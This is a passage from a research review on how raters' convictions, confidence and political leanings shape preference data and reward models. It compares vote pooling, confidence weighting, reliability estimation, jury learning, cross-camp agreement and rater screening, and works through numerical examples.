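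Other evidence gives little support to the idea that strongly political raters dominate reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models varied a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but rankings of the groups by how well each model matched them tended to be similar (average correlation 0.67). Groups with more extreme political ideologies ranked lower than some others, such as people earning less than $30,000 a year.

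The measure could partly explain this. Elle converted each reward model's scores into percentages across the possible survey answers. A reward model that gives several answers similar scores will look more like a group whose members disagree than one whose members nearly all choose the same answer. Strongly ideological groups may simply be more united, which would make them look less like such a model.

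### Partisan knowledge behind neutral answers

Preference training may also change how a model expresses political views more than what it has learned about politics. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained only to predict text, with the Instruct version, which Meta also trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a partisan direction inside the Instruct model, a pattern of internal activity that separates Republican text from Democratic text. Given one tweet from each party, a score along this direction identifies the Republican one about 94% of the time. Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, most about politics or other public issues, and measured each version's activity along the same direction.

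The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and its text often took a side. It completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege" and wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The Instruct model's scores ranged only from −0.01 to 0.39, and it described several points of view for both prompts.

To find out what had changed, Tam separated the internal activity into thousands of smaller patterns. Five of them matched partisan talking points, such as attacks on Joe Biden, and were sometimes active in the base model but never in the Instruct model. When Tam artificially strengthened two of these patterns, the base model's political text changed to match, while the Instruct model's text stayed balanced. In earlier work, however, strengthening the whole partisan direction did make the Instruct model write partisan text. Tam concludes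 that training had disconnected the partisan structure from the model's ordinary answers without removing it.

The comparison covers one fairly small model, and it can't isolate the influence of raters because the Instruct model had also learned to follow instructions. Tam identified the partisan direction using the Instruct model, which makes the base model's scores along it harder to interpret. Some of the difference may come from the task, since a base model continues a sentence in the voice of whoever might have written it, while an assistant replies to it.

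If the finding holds more widely, raters' political leanings could be hard to see in a chatbot's everyday answers. Raters who lean left may still reward balanced answers, especially if the guidelines ask for them, and the model will learn to write them. Tam notes that the studies that find a left-wing lean in language models usually force the model to agree or disagree with a statement. Developers checking whether raters have skewed a model should therefore test it with forced choices as well as open questions.

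### Raters with strong convictions

None of these researchers divided raters by conviction or stated confidence. The direct test would be to train one model on judgments from raters with strong convictions and another on judgments from raters with weak ones, but there may be no published experiment like this.

Such an experiment would need a careful design, because the two models could differ even if strong convictions didn't worsen anyone's judgment. Suppose both groups of raters favour the same one of two answers about immigration, but 90% of those with strong convictions choose it and only 60% of the others do. A reward model trained on the first group's choices would score that answer 2.20 higher than the alternative, while one trained on the second group's would score it 0.41 higher. The first model would favour the answer more strongly simply because its raters agreed more.

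Each group would also need equal numbers of people from the left and the right, so that opposing convictions could cancel out. If the model trained on strong convictions still leaned to one side, that would be much better evidence of skew than the label studies provide. The researchers would also have to test the models on topics nobody had rated, or they could miss a broad shift.

Ali and colleagues' data would allow a rough first attempt. They recorded whether people called themselves "conservative" or only "rather conservative", and "liberal" or only "rather liberal", but merged neighbouring categories because some were small. Separating them again would leave 98 people in the "conservative" group, with 490 ratings of each quality. That is very little training data, and someone can call themselves conservative without holding strong convictions about the gender issues in the prompts.

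## What pooling and weighting do to confident labels

One hundred raters compare two answers about immigration. Sixty prefer answer A and report 60% confidence, while forty prefer answer B and report 95%. The rule the developer uses to pool these judgments into one training signal determines which answer the signal favors.

| Rule | Support for A | Support for B | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
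| Count votes | 60 | 40 | ln(60/40) = 0.41 |
| Weight votes by confidence | 60 × 0.60 = 36 | 40 × 0.95 = 38 | ln(36/38) = −0.05 |
| Treat confidence as a probability | 0.38 | 0.62 | ln(0.38/0.62) = −0.49 |

The developer can treat confidence as a probability by splitting each vote. A rater who is 60% sure of A adds 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, while a rater who is 95% sure of B adds only 0.05 to A. With 60 raters of the first kind and 40 of the second, the average for A is (60 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.38. The sure minority wins easily under this method, but only narrowly if the developer weights votes by confidence.

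Under simple weighting, a rater at 95% confidence counts 1.6 times as much as a rater at 60%. Vote splitting picks the same winner as giving each rater a weight of 2 × confidence − 1. That weight is 0.9 for the sure raters and 0.2 for the others, so a sure rater counts 4.5 times as much. If B's supporters are all at 95% and the other raters are at 60%, B needs 39 supporters out of 100 to win under simple weighting and only 19 under vote splitting.

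Splitting votes makes sense if a rater's 60% estimates the chance that A is better. It makes less sense if the rater means "I prefer A, though I can see the other side", because the split then gives B support the rater didn't intend.

The example is also unusual, because people in Koriat's experiments were generally surer of the majority's answer. If the sixty supporters of A reported 78% confidence and the forty supporters of B reported 62%, roughly the averages in the attitude study, A's advantage would rise from 0.41 to 0.64 with simple weights and to 0.49 with split votes. Using confidence reverses the result only when the minority is much surer than the majority.

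### Confidence labels in real datasets

Researchers have tried vote splitting mainly outside preference data. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) describes an interface that lets each person spread probabilities over several labels for a photograph, because a single label hides the person's doubt. Its dataset has 6,200 such labels for 1,000 images. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) describes a similar method for text. Raters give a label, a confidence from 0 to 1 and an optional second choice. The researchers adjust each rater's confidence statistically before they merge the labels.

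In preference data, confidence ratings may vary too little to make much difference. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports the confidence labels in MultiPref, the preference dataset mentioned earlier. Raters chose "absolutely confident" for 69% of their 41,844 judgments, "fairly confident" for 27%, "not confident" for 3.4% and "random guess" for 0.7%.

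Huang and colleagues dropped the two least confident categories, about 4% of the judgments, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on the rest. After this filtering, the model's win rate against older GPT-4 models rose from 43.7% to 45.2% on 500 difficult questions. On 805 more ordinary requests, it fell from 39.5% to 38.7%, but rose from 35.6% to 36.1% when adjusted for answer length. These small, mixed changes give little reason to filter by confidence. The researchers used only helpfulness ratings, so the test also provides little evidence about contested content.

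### Giving confident dissent less weight

A developer who worries about very certain raters might give their unusual judgments less weight. Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, tested this on a dataset in which 43 people rated 90 German sentences about women. Some sentences were positive, some neutral and some hateful. Participants rated each sentence's hatefulness from 1 to 7 and then their confidence from 1 to 5. For every rating, the researchers calculated:

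distance = |average score from all other raters − this rater's score|

They standardised distance and confidence within each rater and sorted the ratings into four groups.

| Confidence | Distance from others | Researchers' name | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | Collective opinion | 1,137 |
| High | Large | Subjective opinion | 881 |
| Low | Small | Collective uncertainty | 775 |
| Low | Large | Subjective uncertainty | 570 |

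Confident ratings were only slightly more likely than unsure ones to lie far from other people's average (about 44% compared with 42%). A rating counts as confident here if the rater's confidence was high for that person, as in Koriat's standardised ratings. A rating far from the average doesn't always mean disagreement about the label. For example, a 7 is far from an average of 5, but both scores count as hateful.

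Alaçam and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each rater to predict which sentences that rater would call hateful. They started from either a general German language model or one already trained to detect hate speech. During training, they reduced the weight of one group of ratings at a time. One version lowered the weight of every rating in the group from 1 to 0.3. The other made larger reductions for ratings further from the average on both measures.

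The table gives average F1 scores, which combine the share of hateful sentences a classifier finds with how often it is right when it calls a sentence hateful. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Ratings given less weight | General model, fixed cut | General model, mainly extremes | Hate speech model, fixed cut | Hate speech model, mainly extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .574 | .574 | .679 | .679 |
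| Confident, far from others | .544 | .628 | .675 | .668 |
| Unsure, far from others | .556 | .586 | .671 | .618 |
| Unsure, close to others | .592 | .603 | .649 | .675 |

Giving all confident dissent less weight reduced the general model's score from .574 to .544. The researchers conclude that these ratings contained useful information. Discounting mainly the extremes raised the score to .628, which they think means the most extreme confident dissent interfered with the model's training. The hate speech model's score hardly changed in either case. It fell most when the researchers discounted the extremes among unsure dissenting ratings, which a developer would probably have considered noise.

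These differences may be mostly chance. Each rater judged at most 90 sentences, and the researchers kept a tenth of them for testing, so they tested each classifier on about nine sentences. They also left out ten raters who had too few ratings in some groups. Reducing the weight of extreme ratings improved the general model whichever group they came from, and reducing the weight of randomly chosen ratings sometimes helped too. The rise to .628 may therefore have little to do with confident dissent.

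The experiment also trained each classifier on only one person's labels, so its results concern whether a rater's confident dissent helps predict that rater's later judgments. To the extent that it does, the dissent reflects a real view. But the results can't show how that dissent would affect a reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices.

### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Developers can ignore what raters report about their confidence and estimate their reliability from their answers. Most methods of this kind descend from an algorithm that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every item has one correct label, which nobody can see, and estimates the labels and the raters' error rates together:

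1. Take the majority's answer as the provisional correct label for each item.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives the correct label, and which mistakes the rater tends to make.
3. Work out the most probable label for each item again, with more weight on the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

With two possible labels, and one accuracy figure q for each rater, a rater's vote has the weight:

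weight = ln(q / (1 − q))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right half the time gets zero. A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the algorithm counts their vote for B as evidence for A.

Weighting raters by their estimated reliability works well when correct labels exist. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations in which twelve raters, two of them deliberately wrong, sorted products into categories. With five labels per product, majority vote recovered 87.3% of the correct categories, while the Dawid-Skene method, which weights raters this way, recovered 94.4%. When mediocre raters replaced the two deliberately wrong ones, the method's advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

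On contested content, the same calculation can mistake a principled minority for bad raters. Suppose that 80% of the items in a project concern recipes and 20% concern immigration. All the raters are equally good at judging recipes. On immigration, most of them always prefer the answer in favour of higher immigration, a firm minority always prefers the other answer, and a few have no opinion and choose at random. If the algorithm takes the majority's answers as correct, it estimates:

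| Rater | Correct on recipes | Correct on immigration | Overall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, majority side | 90% | 100% | 92% | 2.44 |
| No opinion on immigration | 90% | 50% | 82% | 1.52 |
| Firm, minority side | 90% | 0% | 72% | 0.94 |

The algorithm gives raters with a firm minority view less weight than raters who chose at random. This also reduces their influence over recipes, which they judge as well as anyone. If two firm majority raters and three firm minority raters compare a new pair of answers about immigration, the majority raters' weights add up to 4.88 and the minority raters' to 2.83. The algorithm gives the majority side's answer an 89% chance of being correct, even though three of the five raters preferred the other answer.

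Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, found this problem in simulated data. They created 150 raters, assigned 80% to a majority and 20% to a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the two groups disagreed about more of the items, the Dawid-Skene method and several of its successors still recovered the majority's opinions but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's. The methods also estimated raters' competence poorly. Scores from MACE, a widely used successor, correlated at only 0.58 with the raters' true competence.

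Ivey and colleagues' own method, NUTMEG, assumes one correct label per group rather than one for everybody, so raters look careless only when they disagree with their own group, even if that group disagrees with the others. With NUTMEG, the correlation with true competence rose to 0.81. But the method needs plenty of data from small groups. When the minority made up 30% of the raters, NUTMEG recovered 92% of its opinions with five labels per item. When the minority made up 10%, NUTMEG needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy.

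NUTMEG was also tested on real data, with groups defined by traits such as age, race and education. It helped a model predict ratings of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues found that many of the offensiveness items were highly subjective. For example, some people objected to an encouraging remark because it contained a swear word. Demographic groups may not capture these disagreements, and a rater whose firm view is rare within their own group would still look careless.

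### Reliability weights in preference training

Huang and colleagues applied the Dawid-Skene approach to preference training in July 2026. Their method estimates whether the true preference for each pair is A, B or a tie, and removes the pairs it considers ties. It then gives each remaining pair a weight in training:

weight = ½ × (tanh(1 − H) + 1)

H measures how divided the raters are, after weighting them by reliability and ignoring tie votes. It is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, an evenly split pair gets 0.50, and a pair split 60 to 40 among equally reliable raters gets 0.51. Divided pairs that stay in the data therefore keep more than half the influence of unanimous ones.

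Many pairs don't stay, however. Using reliability estimates instead of a simple pooled vote raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues see this as removing noise, and they give a harmless example of a badly divided pair, two answers about how to keep food warm. But the method can't distinguish disagreements over taste from disagreements over principle, such as those about asylum.

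The resulting Llama model beat its GPT-4 opponent on 46.6% of the difficult questions, compared with 45.2% after confidence filtering and 43.7% after ordinary DPO. Estimated reliability helped slightly more than stated confidence did. It is less clear whether the method worked by identifying good raters. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each rating, so the researchers used a rating's place in the list as a stand-in for the person. Most scores improved on HelpSteer2 too, which suggests that some of the benefit may come from removing pairs that divided the raters. In MultiPref, which does identify raters, the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few items.

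Huang and colleagues write that their "latent true preference" is a statistical tool, not meant to impose one objectively correct answer. But the training algorithm still treats this preference as the correct answer, because it raises the probability of whichever response the method picks.

### Confidence from a small model

Confidence can also come from a model instead of a person. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on 30% of the human choices in several preference datasets. They used it to choose the better answer in the remaining pairs, and then trained a larger model on these choices. Each pair had the weight:

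weight = 2 × (P − 0.5)

Each pair's weight is 2P − 1, where P is the probability that the small model gives to the answer it prefers. A pair at 60% therefore has a weight of 0.2, and a pair at 95% has 0.9. Splitting votes gives the same formula, with the rater's confidence in place of P.

Larger models trained this way scored higher on average than models trained on all the human choices. The averages were 70.6% against 65.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 68.8% against 66.4% for a smaller OPT model. The score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model rated the trained model's answer above the starting model's. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Their small models matched the human choices on 63% to 69% of pairs, so the gain did not come from copying individual human choices accurately. If the reward model gives higher ratings to answers that fit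 common preferences, the scores would also favour a method that discards unusual ones.

A small model becomes confident where the choices in its training data follow a pattern it can learn, regardless of how sure the raters were. If it learned that raters prefer answers like A 60% of the time, it would choose A with a weight of 0.2, and the forty people who were 95% sure of B would have no further effect. If the pool leaned heavily to one side on immigration, the model would probably be confident about immigration, and the weights would strengthen the lean. Selecting data by a model's confidence therefore reduces the influence of a minority who are very sure, but it doesn't correct for a pool in which most raters lean the same way.

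### What majority vote hides

If 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B, counting every vote preserves that split. With a majority vote, the developer records only that A won, as if all 100 raters had chosen it. If this were the only pair in the data, a larger difference in reward would always make A's recorded win more probable, so no finite difference would fit best. In practice, other pairs and the limited length of training stop the difference from growing forever.

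Turning votes into a single winner can also exaggerate small differences. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, answers in position A won 57 prompts, those in B won 36 and those in C won 14. Yet most raters accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. With only three raters per prompt, ties must have been common, so how the researchers broke them may explain part of A's apparent lead.

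*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares majority vote with two alternatives on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about nearly half the posts in the training set. On 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, the raters were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

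Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of these splits. The raters had marked the words that led them to their label. In 73% of the pairs who disagreed on the label, the words both raters marked made up at least 30% of all the words either marked. Some pairs marked exactly the same words. They had apparently noticed the same things but drawn the line between offensive and hateful in different places.

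Muhumuza and colleagues trained one classifier on majority votes and another on soft labels, in which a two-to-one split becomes 67% and 33%. A third classifier had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and its prediction was the average of these outputs.

| Measure | Majority vote | Soft labels | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
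| Accuracy where raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hate speech or offensive posts | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

The researchers conclude that no training method can recover what majority vote discards, and that developers have to change how they collect labels. The accuracy figures only weakly support this. They appear to measure agreement with the majority's label, so a classifier that gave the minority's answer would be scored as wrong. When three raters split two to one, a rater picked at random matches the majority only 67% of the time, so an accuracy of 58% is not as poor as it looks. Averaging the separate outputs also pools the raters again, which may erase minority views that the classifier had learned.

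The confidence figures are more useful. The classifier trained on majority votes was the most confident when it mislabeled posts that had divided the raters. HateXplain doesn't record how sure the raters were, but the same votes would produce the same label even if all three had been guessing. A model can therefore sound certain because of how the votes were pooled, whether or not the raters were certain.

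Soft labels seem to help a little with this problem, since they reduced confidence in wrong answers without noticeably reducing accuracy. The choice of pooling rule also seems to matter. In Ali and colleagues' comparison, averaging changed the model more than majority voting did.

### Rewards that record disagreement

A standard reward model gives each answer a single number, so it can't distinguish indifference between two answers from a split between two determined camps. The rewards should be equal in both cases, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that in practice the rewards differ. The researchers trained a reward model on pooled 1-to-5 scores from HelpSteer2. The average gap between the two rewards was 1.57 for pairs on which the raters agreed and 0.86 for pairs that most raters called a tie. When different raters strongly preferred different answers,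 the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

Training Bradley-Terry reward models on every rater's vote did not make their scores reflect disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues tested how often a model gave a smaller score gap to a pair of responses that strongly divided raters than to a pair on which raters agreed. The models did so 44% to 49% of the time, whether trained on pooled labels or all the votes, while guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

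Their alternative gives each answer a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how much people differ about it. For each pair, the model predicts a spread of opinions about the difference in reward. During training, a difference smaller than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference.

The table compares two pairs whose average difference is zero, assuming that opinions follow a bell curve.

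| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference | Strong preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | Less than 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

An ordinary reward model would treat the two pairs alike. The new kind can represent that almost half the raters feel strongly about one of the pairs. It also uses the strength of each preference, which developers lose when they reduce ratings to wins and losses.

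This method detected divided pairs 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2, and predicted individual choices as well as the standard models did. A related method that predicts the whole distribution of scores reached 65% in HelpSteer2. These are modest improvements on guessing. Most of the disagreements had little to do with values. In samples from the two datasets, answer length played a part in 38% and 44% of disagreements, while whether to comply or refuse played a part in 5% and 4%.

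Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divided pairs after detecting them, or handling them specially, for example by having the model follow a consistent policy. Removing them would discard confident labels from both sides, along with the information that people disagree.

### Choosing a jury

Other methods predict how each person would rate an answer and pool the predictions later. Xu and Jurgens describe models with a separate output for each rater, and models that represent each rater as a point in a shared space, so that people with similar habits lie close together. The second kind can handle thousands of raters who have each labelled only a few items.

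Jury learning builds on this idea. The model predicts each rater's vote from the text and the rater's past labels and background, and the developer decides who sits on the jury. If the supporters of A and B in the opening example come from opposite political sides, a representative jury would still prefer A by 60 to 40, while a jury with equal numbers from each side would be tied. A developer who thinks refugees understand the harm better could give them half the seats.

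The advantage is that the developer has to choose the weights openly, whereas majority vote and reliability estimates set them without anyone deciding whose view should count. Xu and Jurgens similarly call pooling a normative choice, not only a technical one. They also warn that a model trained on few labels from a group may predict a stereotype of that group instead of its members' opinions.

Predicted juries may also favour people with firm views, because a rater who always applies the same principle is easier to predict than one who wavers. The model would probably represent the firm rater more faithfully. None of these studies tested this, but a developer could by comparing prediction errors for raters with strong and weak convictions.

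### Agreement across opposed camps

A developer can also reward answers that people on opposite sides both approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch on Twitter, now X. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that selects which notes to display. It predicts each rating as:

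rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user × f_note

Here μ is the average rating, i_user is how generous the user tends to be, and i_note is how helpful the note seems after the algorithm accounts for the other terms. The two f terms place users and notes on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from the ratings alone. Their product is positive when a note suits the user's side and negative when it doesn't. The algorithm selects notes with a high i_note, so approval from only one side does little to get a note selected.

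For example, 60 users on the left and 40 on the right rate two notes. Everyone on the left finds the first note helpful and nobody on the right does, so its average is 60%. The second note is rated helpful by 55% of each side, so an ordinary average favours the first. The algorithm attributes the first note's ratings mostly to the users' side and scores it at roughly 50%, halfway between the two sides' averages. The second note keeps its 55% and ranks higher.

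In a survey experiment, the notes the algorithm selected did better on the researchers' main measures than the notes with the highest average ratings. On Twitter itself, people who saw the selected notes were significantly less likely to share the posts. All the researchers worked for Twitter, and the notes were mostly about facts, so the results don't show that the same rule would improve preference data on contested content.

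If a developer applied it to the hundred raters, and they had split along political lines, A and B would score about the same, even though A has more supporters and B has surer ones. An answer that most people on each side found acceptable would beat both. To find the sides, the developer would need to know which ratings came from the same person. MultiPref includes this information and has about 184 judgments per rater, though probably few about politics. HelpSteer2 does not include it.

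The rule can work badly when one camp is right. If the other camp rejects an accurate statistic about asylum seekers, an answer that leaves the statistic out may score higher than one that includes it. The rule also protects only the camps that the algorithm can identify. Refugees who are certain that an answer is dangerous may be too few to form a separate camp, in which case the algorithm would treat their ratings as ordinary variation between users.

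## Choosing, screening and instructing raters

A pooling rule can only combine the ratings a developer has collected. Those ratings depend on which raters the developer hires, which it rejects and what it asks the rest, and each of these decisions can create or reduce skew.

### Screening out strong convictions

Suppose a developer rejects every applicant who reports a strong moral conviction about immigration. The pool of 100 applicants matches the population the developer wants to represent. Fifty prefer answer A, which argues for lower immigration, and fifty prefer answer B, which argues for higher immigration. Thirty of B's supporters and ten of A's hold strong convictions.

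| Raters kept | Prefer A | Prefer B | A's share | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| Only those without strong convictions | 40 | 20 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Only those with strong convictions | 10 | 30 | 25% | −1.10 |

Screening turned an even split into a two-to-one lead for A, even though nobody changed their mind. If strong convictions had been equally common on both sides, the split would have stayed even.

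Screening can also reduce skew. If people with strong convictions seek out immigration tasks, they may make up a far larger share of the rater pool than of the population. To find out whether they do, developers need a survey of how strongly the population feels about immigration. They could then use the survey to weight the raters to match the population, without having to reject anyone.

Some evidence suggests that choosing moderates changes the labels. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju describe a study in which crowd workers judged the political bias of statements. Self-described moderates saw less bias than others, while conservatives saw more bias in both directions. A developer who prioritized moderate workers, as Draws and colleagues advise, might therefore get fewer statements labelled as biased.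 Whether that is an improvement depends on whose standard of bias is right.

At least one developer has filtered in the opposite direction. Anthropic's early project kept a comparison only if the rater's preference was stronger than the weakest option on the scale, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025). This is much milder than keeping only raters with strong convictions, because someone can strongly prefer one answer without any moral view on the subject. Still, if people on one side of an issue have strong preferences more often, the filter favours that side. For Llama 2, Meta used the strength of each preference to train the reward model to score answers further apart when raters strongly preferred one.

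### Screening for agreement

Developers seem to screen for agreement more often than for conviction. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two standard criteria: how often raters agree with each other and how often they agree with experts. OpenAI's researchers compared applicants' answers with their own when screening raters for an early model that they aligned to their own preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, both for flagging sensitive text and for comparing model responses.

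A cutoff like this can remove people with firm minority views while keeping people with no view. Suppose 30% of the test items are contested, and every applicant agrees with the researchers on 95% of the others. An applicant who disagrees with the researchers on every contested item agrees with them on 66.5% of the whole test and fails. One who guesses on the contested items agrees on 81.5% and passes. If only 10% of the items were contested, both applicants would pass.

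OpenAI's researchers also looked for people who were highly likely to detect and respond to sensitive content. Such a pool will probably flag more text than the public would. A cautious company may want that, but it skews the data if the aim is to represent the public. In its early project, Anthropic chose the most prolific workers rather than filtering them by agreement, partly in the hope of collecting diverse opinions.

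Screening raters for consistency can also change the results. In the PluriHarms data, dropping the less consistent half of raters would raise the average harm score and change some majority verdicts.

### Balancing and reweighting

Early preference datasets relied on few raters, 30 to 40 in the projects that disclosed the number, according to Chalkidis. A pool that small can lean to one side by chance. If 8 of 40 raters are very certain and each is equally likely to be on either side of an issue, there is a 29% chance that at least six of the eight are on the same side. Asking the same people to rate more items won't correct the imbalance.

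Developers can instead recruit equal numbers from each side, but this is difficult in practice. OpenAI's researchers wrote that, for legal reasons, they couldn't hire contractors on demographic criteria. They asked applicants to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech, which measures confidence more than background. Some survey platforms let researchers recruit by party, but the platforms' records can be out of date. In the experiments on Democrats and Republicans described below, about 6% of recruits reported a different affiliation from the one on file.

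Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans can still differ in how strongly they feel, as A's and B's supporters did in the example. Balancing raters' opinions on each topic would be more precise. Hube and colleagues propose a way to measure these opinions. Workers first label statements on ten controversial topics as biased or neutral, with two statements on each side of each topic. They then report how far they agree with a main statement on each topic, such as "Abortion should be legal". If workers tend to label statements neutral when they agree with them, their opinions are affecting their labels. The researchers suggest balancing the opinions or giving strongly biased workers less weight, but the paper presents only the design and no results.

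A developer who already has an unbalanced pool can reweight it. Xu and colleagues recommend this as a correction after recruiting with quotas, as survey researchers do. Each rater's weight is:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a version of this in a simulation. They took 3,000 tweets with many labels each and created two kinds of rater: lenient raters, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive, and strict raters, who were more likely to. The population had equal numbers of both, but the pool had six lenient raters and three strict ones per tweet. The formula gives the lenient raters a weight of 0.75 and the strict ones 1.5. Because the strict weight is twice the lenient one, the researchers copied each strict rater's label once, which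 gave each tweet six labels of each kind.

They then trained classifiers on the original and adjusted labels. With the unbalanced labels, the classifier's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive was further from the share of people who had called it offensive. This error grew as the two kinds of rater diverged. With copied labels, the classifier performed almost the same as one trained on labels from a balanced pool. For hate speech, which was rarer, the benefit was clear only on tweets that the original raters had disagreed about.

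The pools were almost equally accurate at the yes-or-no decision, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The probabilities matter more for preference data, because a reward model uses the share of raters who chose an answer to learn how much better that answer is.

The simulation assumes that the strict raters in the pool are typical of strict people in general. This may not hold in real pools, because the few conservatives who sign up for rating work may differ from other conservatives, and reweighting would amplify those differences. Reweighting also cannot make up for a group with no raters in the pool, and it makes the average less precise. If a pool of 100 has 90 people from one side and 10 from the other, weighting the sides equally gives an average only as precise as one from 36 people in a balanced pool.

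### What experts add

People who study hate speech or label it professionally might be better raters than crowd workers. The best-known comparison, Waseem's from 2016, used feminist and antiracist activists as its experts. According to *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), amateurs were more likely than the activists to mislabel content as racist or sexist.

Activists presumably hold strong convictions about racism and sexism, yet they used these labels more sparingly than amateurs did. This fits poorly with the view that strong convictions make raters label too much as harmful. The activists' knowledge may explain the difference. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that untrained crowd workers are prone to "keyword-spotting", or labelling a post by the words in it. But "mislabel" here means disagreeing with the activists, so the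 comparison can't show that the activists were right.

Experts can find more hate than some lay raters do. In the misogyny study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, experts used the hate speech label more often than left-leaning workers but less often than right-leaning workers.

It is also unclear whether experts agree with each other more than non-experts do. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* predicts that they will, because they share knowledge of the field, and cites Waseem as support. But Waseem's paper doesn't report agreement among the experts. The three psychiatrists who scored AI answers about mental health disagreed a lot.

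Training can increase agreement, but partly by narrowing the range of views. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022), 27 undergraduates spent two months learning to recognise moral concerns, such as loyalty and fairness, in Reddit comments. The researchers then chose five of them to do most of the labelling, partly for their agreement with others and partly for their commitment to the project. They warn that focusing on agreement can suppress real variation in moral judgment, and they told the coders not to ignore their own beliefs to reach agreement. Selecting coders partly for agreement works against that advice. The coders also leaned liberal and came from wealthier families than the average American.

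There is little evidence on whether experts are more confident than lay raters. Trager and colleagues had their coders report how confident they were, but no lay raters labelled the same comments.

Experts can err in the same direction even on factual questions. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals and laypeople to estimate the prices of 90 artworks. The professionals were better at telling cheap works from expensive ones, but both groups guessed too low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, while a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each professional had a sensible reason to guess low, because expensive works are rare, but a majority vote counted that reason once for every professional.

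On contested content, developers can divide the work. For two answers about asylum, immigration lawyers could mark the false claims, and a broader pool could judge the answers once those claims are corrected. If the lawyers also choose the better answer, the developer treats their political views as legal expertise. Restricting experts to the facts also saves money. Recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, which would pay for about 54 hours of work at the rate in the party experiments below (roughly $7.40 an hour).

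Some knowledge comes from experience rather than a profession. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* uses crowd workers' identities as a stand-in for expertise, partly because activists are hard to recruit in large numbers. Someone who has experienced racist abuse may recognise a veiled insult that a linguist would miss. But knowing what the words mean and do doesn't settle how a model should weigh the insult against free speech.

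### Changing what raters have to answer

Instructions can reduce the influence of raters' opinions without excluding anyone. The simplest method is to tell raters in advance which principle takes priority when two conflict. Chalkidis reports that OpenAI's early raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Such a rule gives raters who would have put free speech or safety first less freedom to do so. Chalkidis found that developers rarely disclose any order of priority.

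*Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites research in which the gap between social groups varied widely depending on the guidelines. It also cites a 2019 experiment in which two instructions reduced bias in subjective labels. One reminded workers of their possible biases, and the other asked them to consider how other workers might respond.

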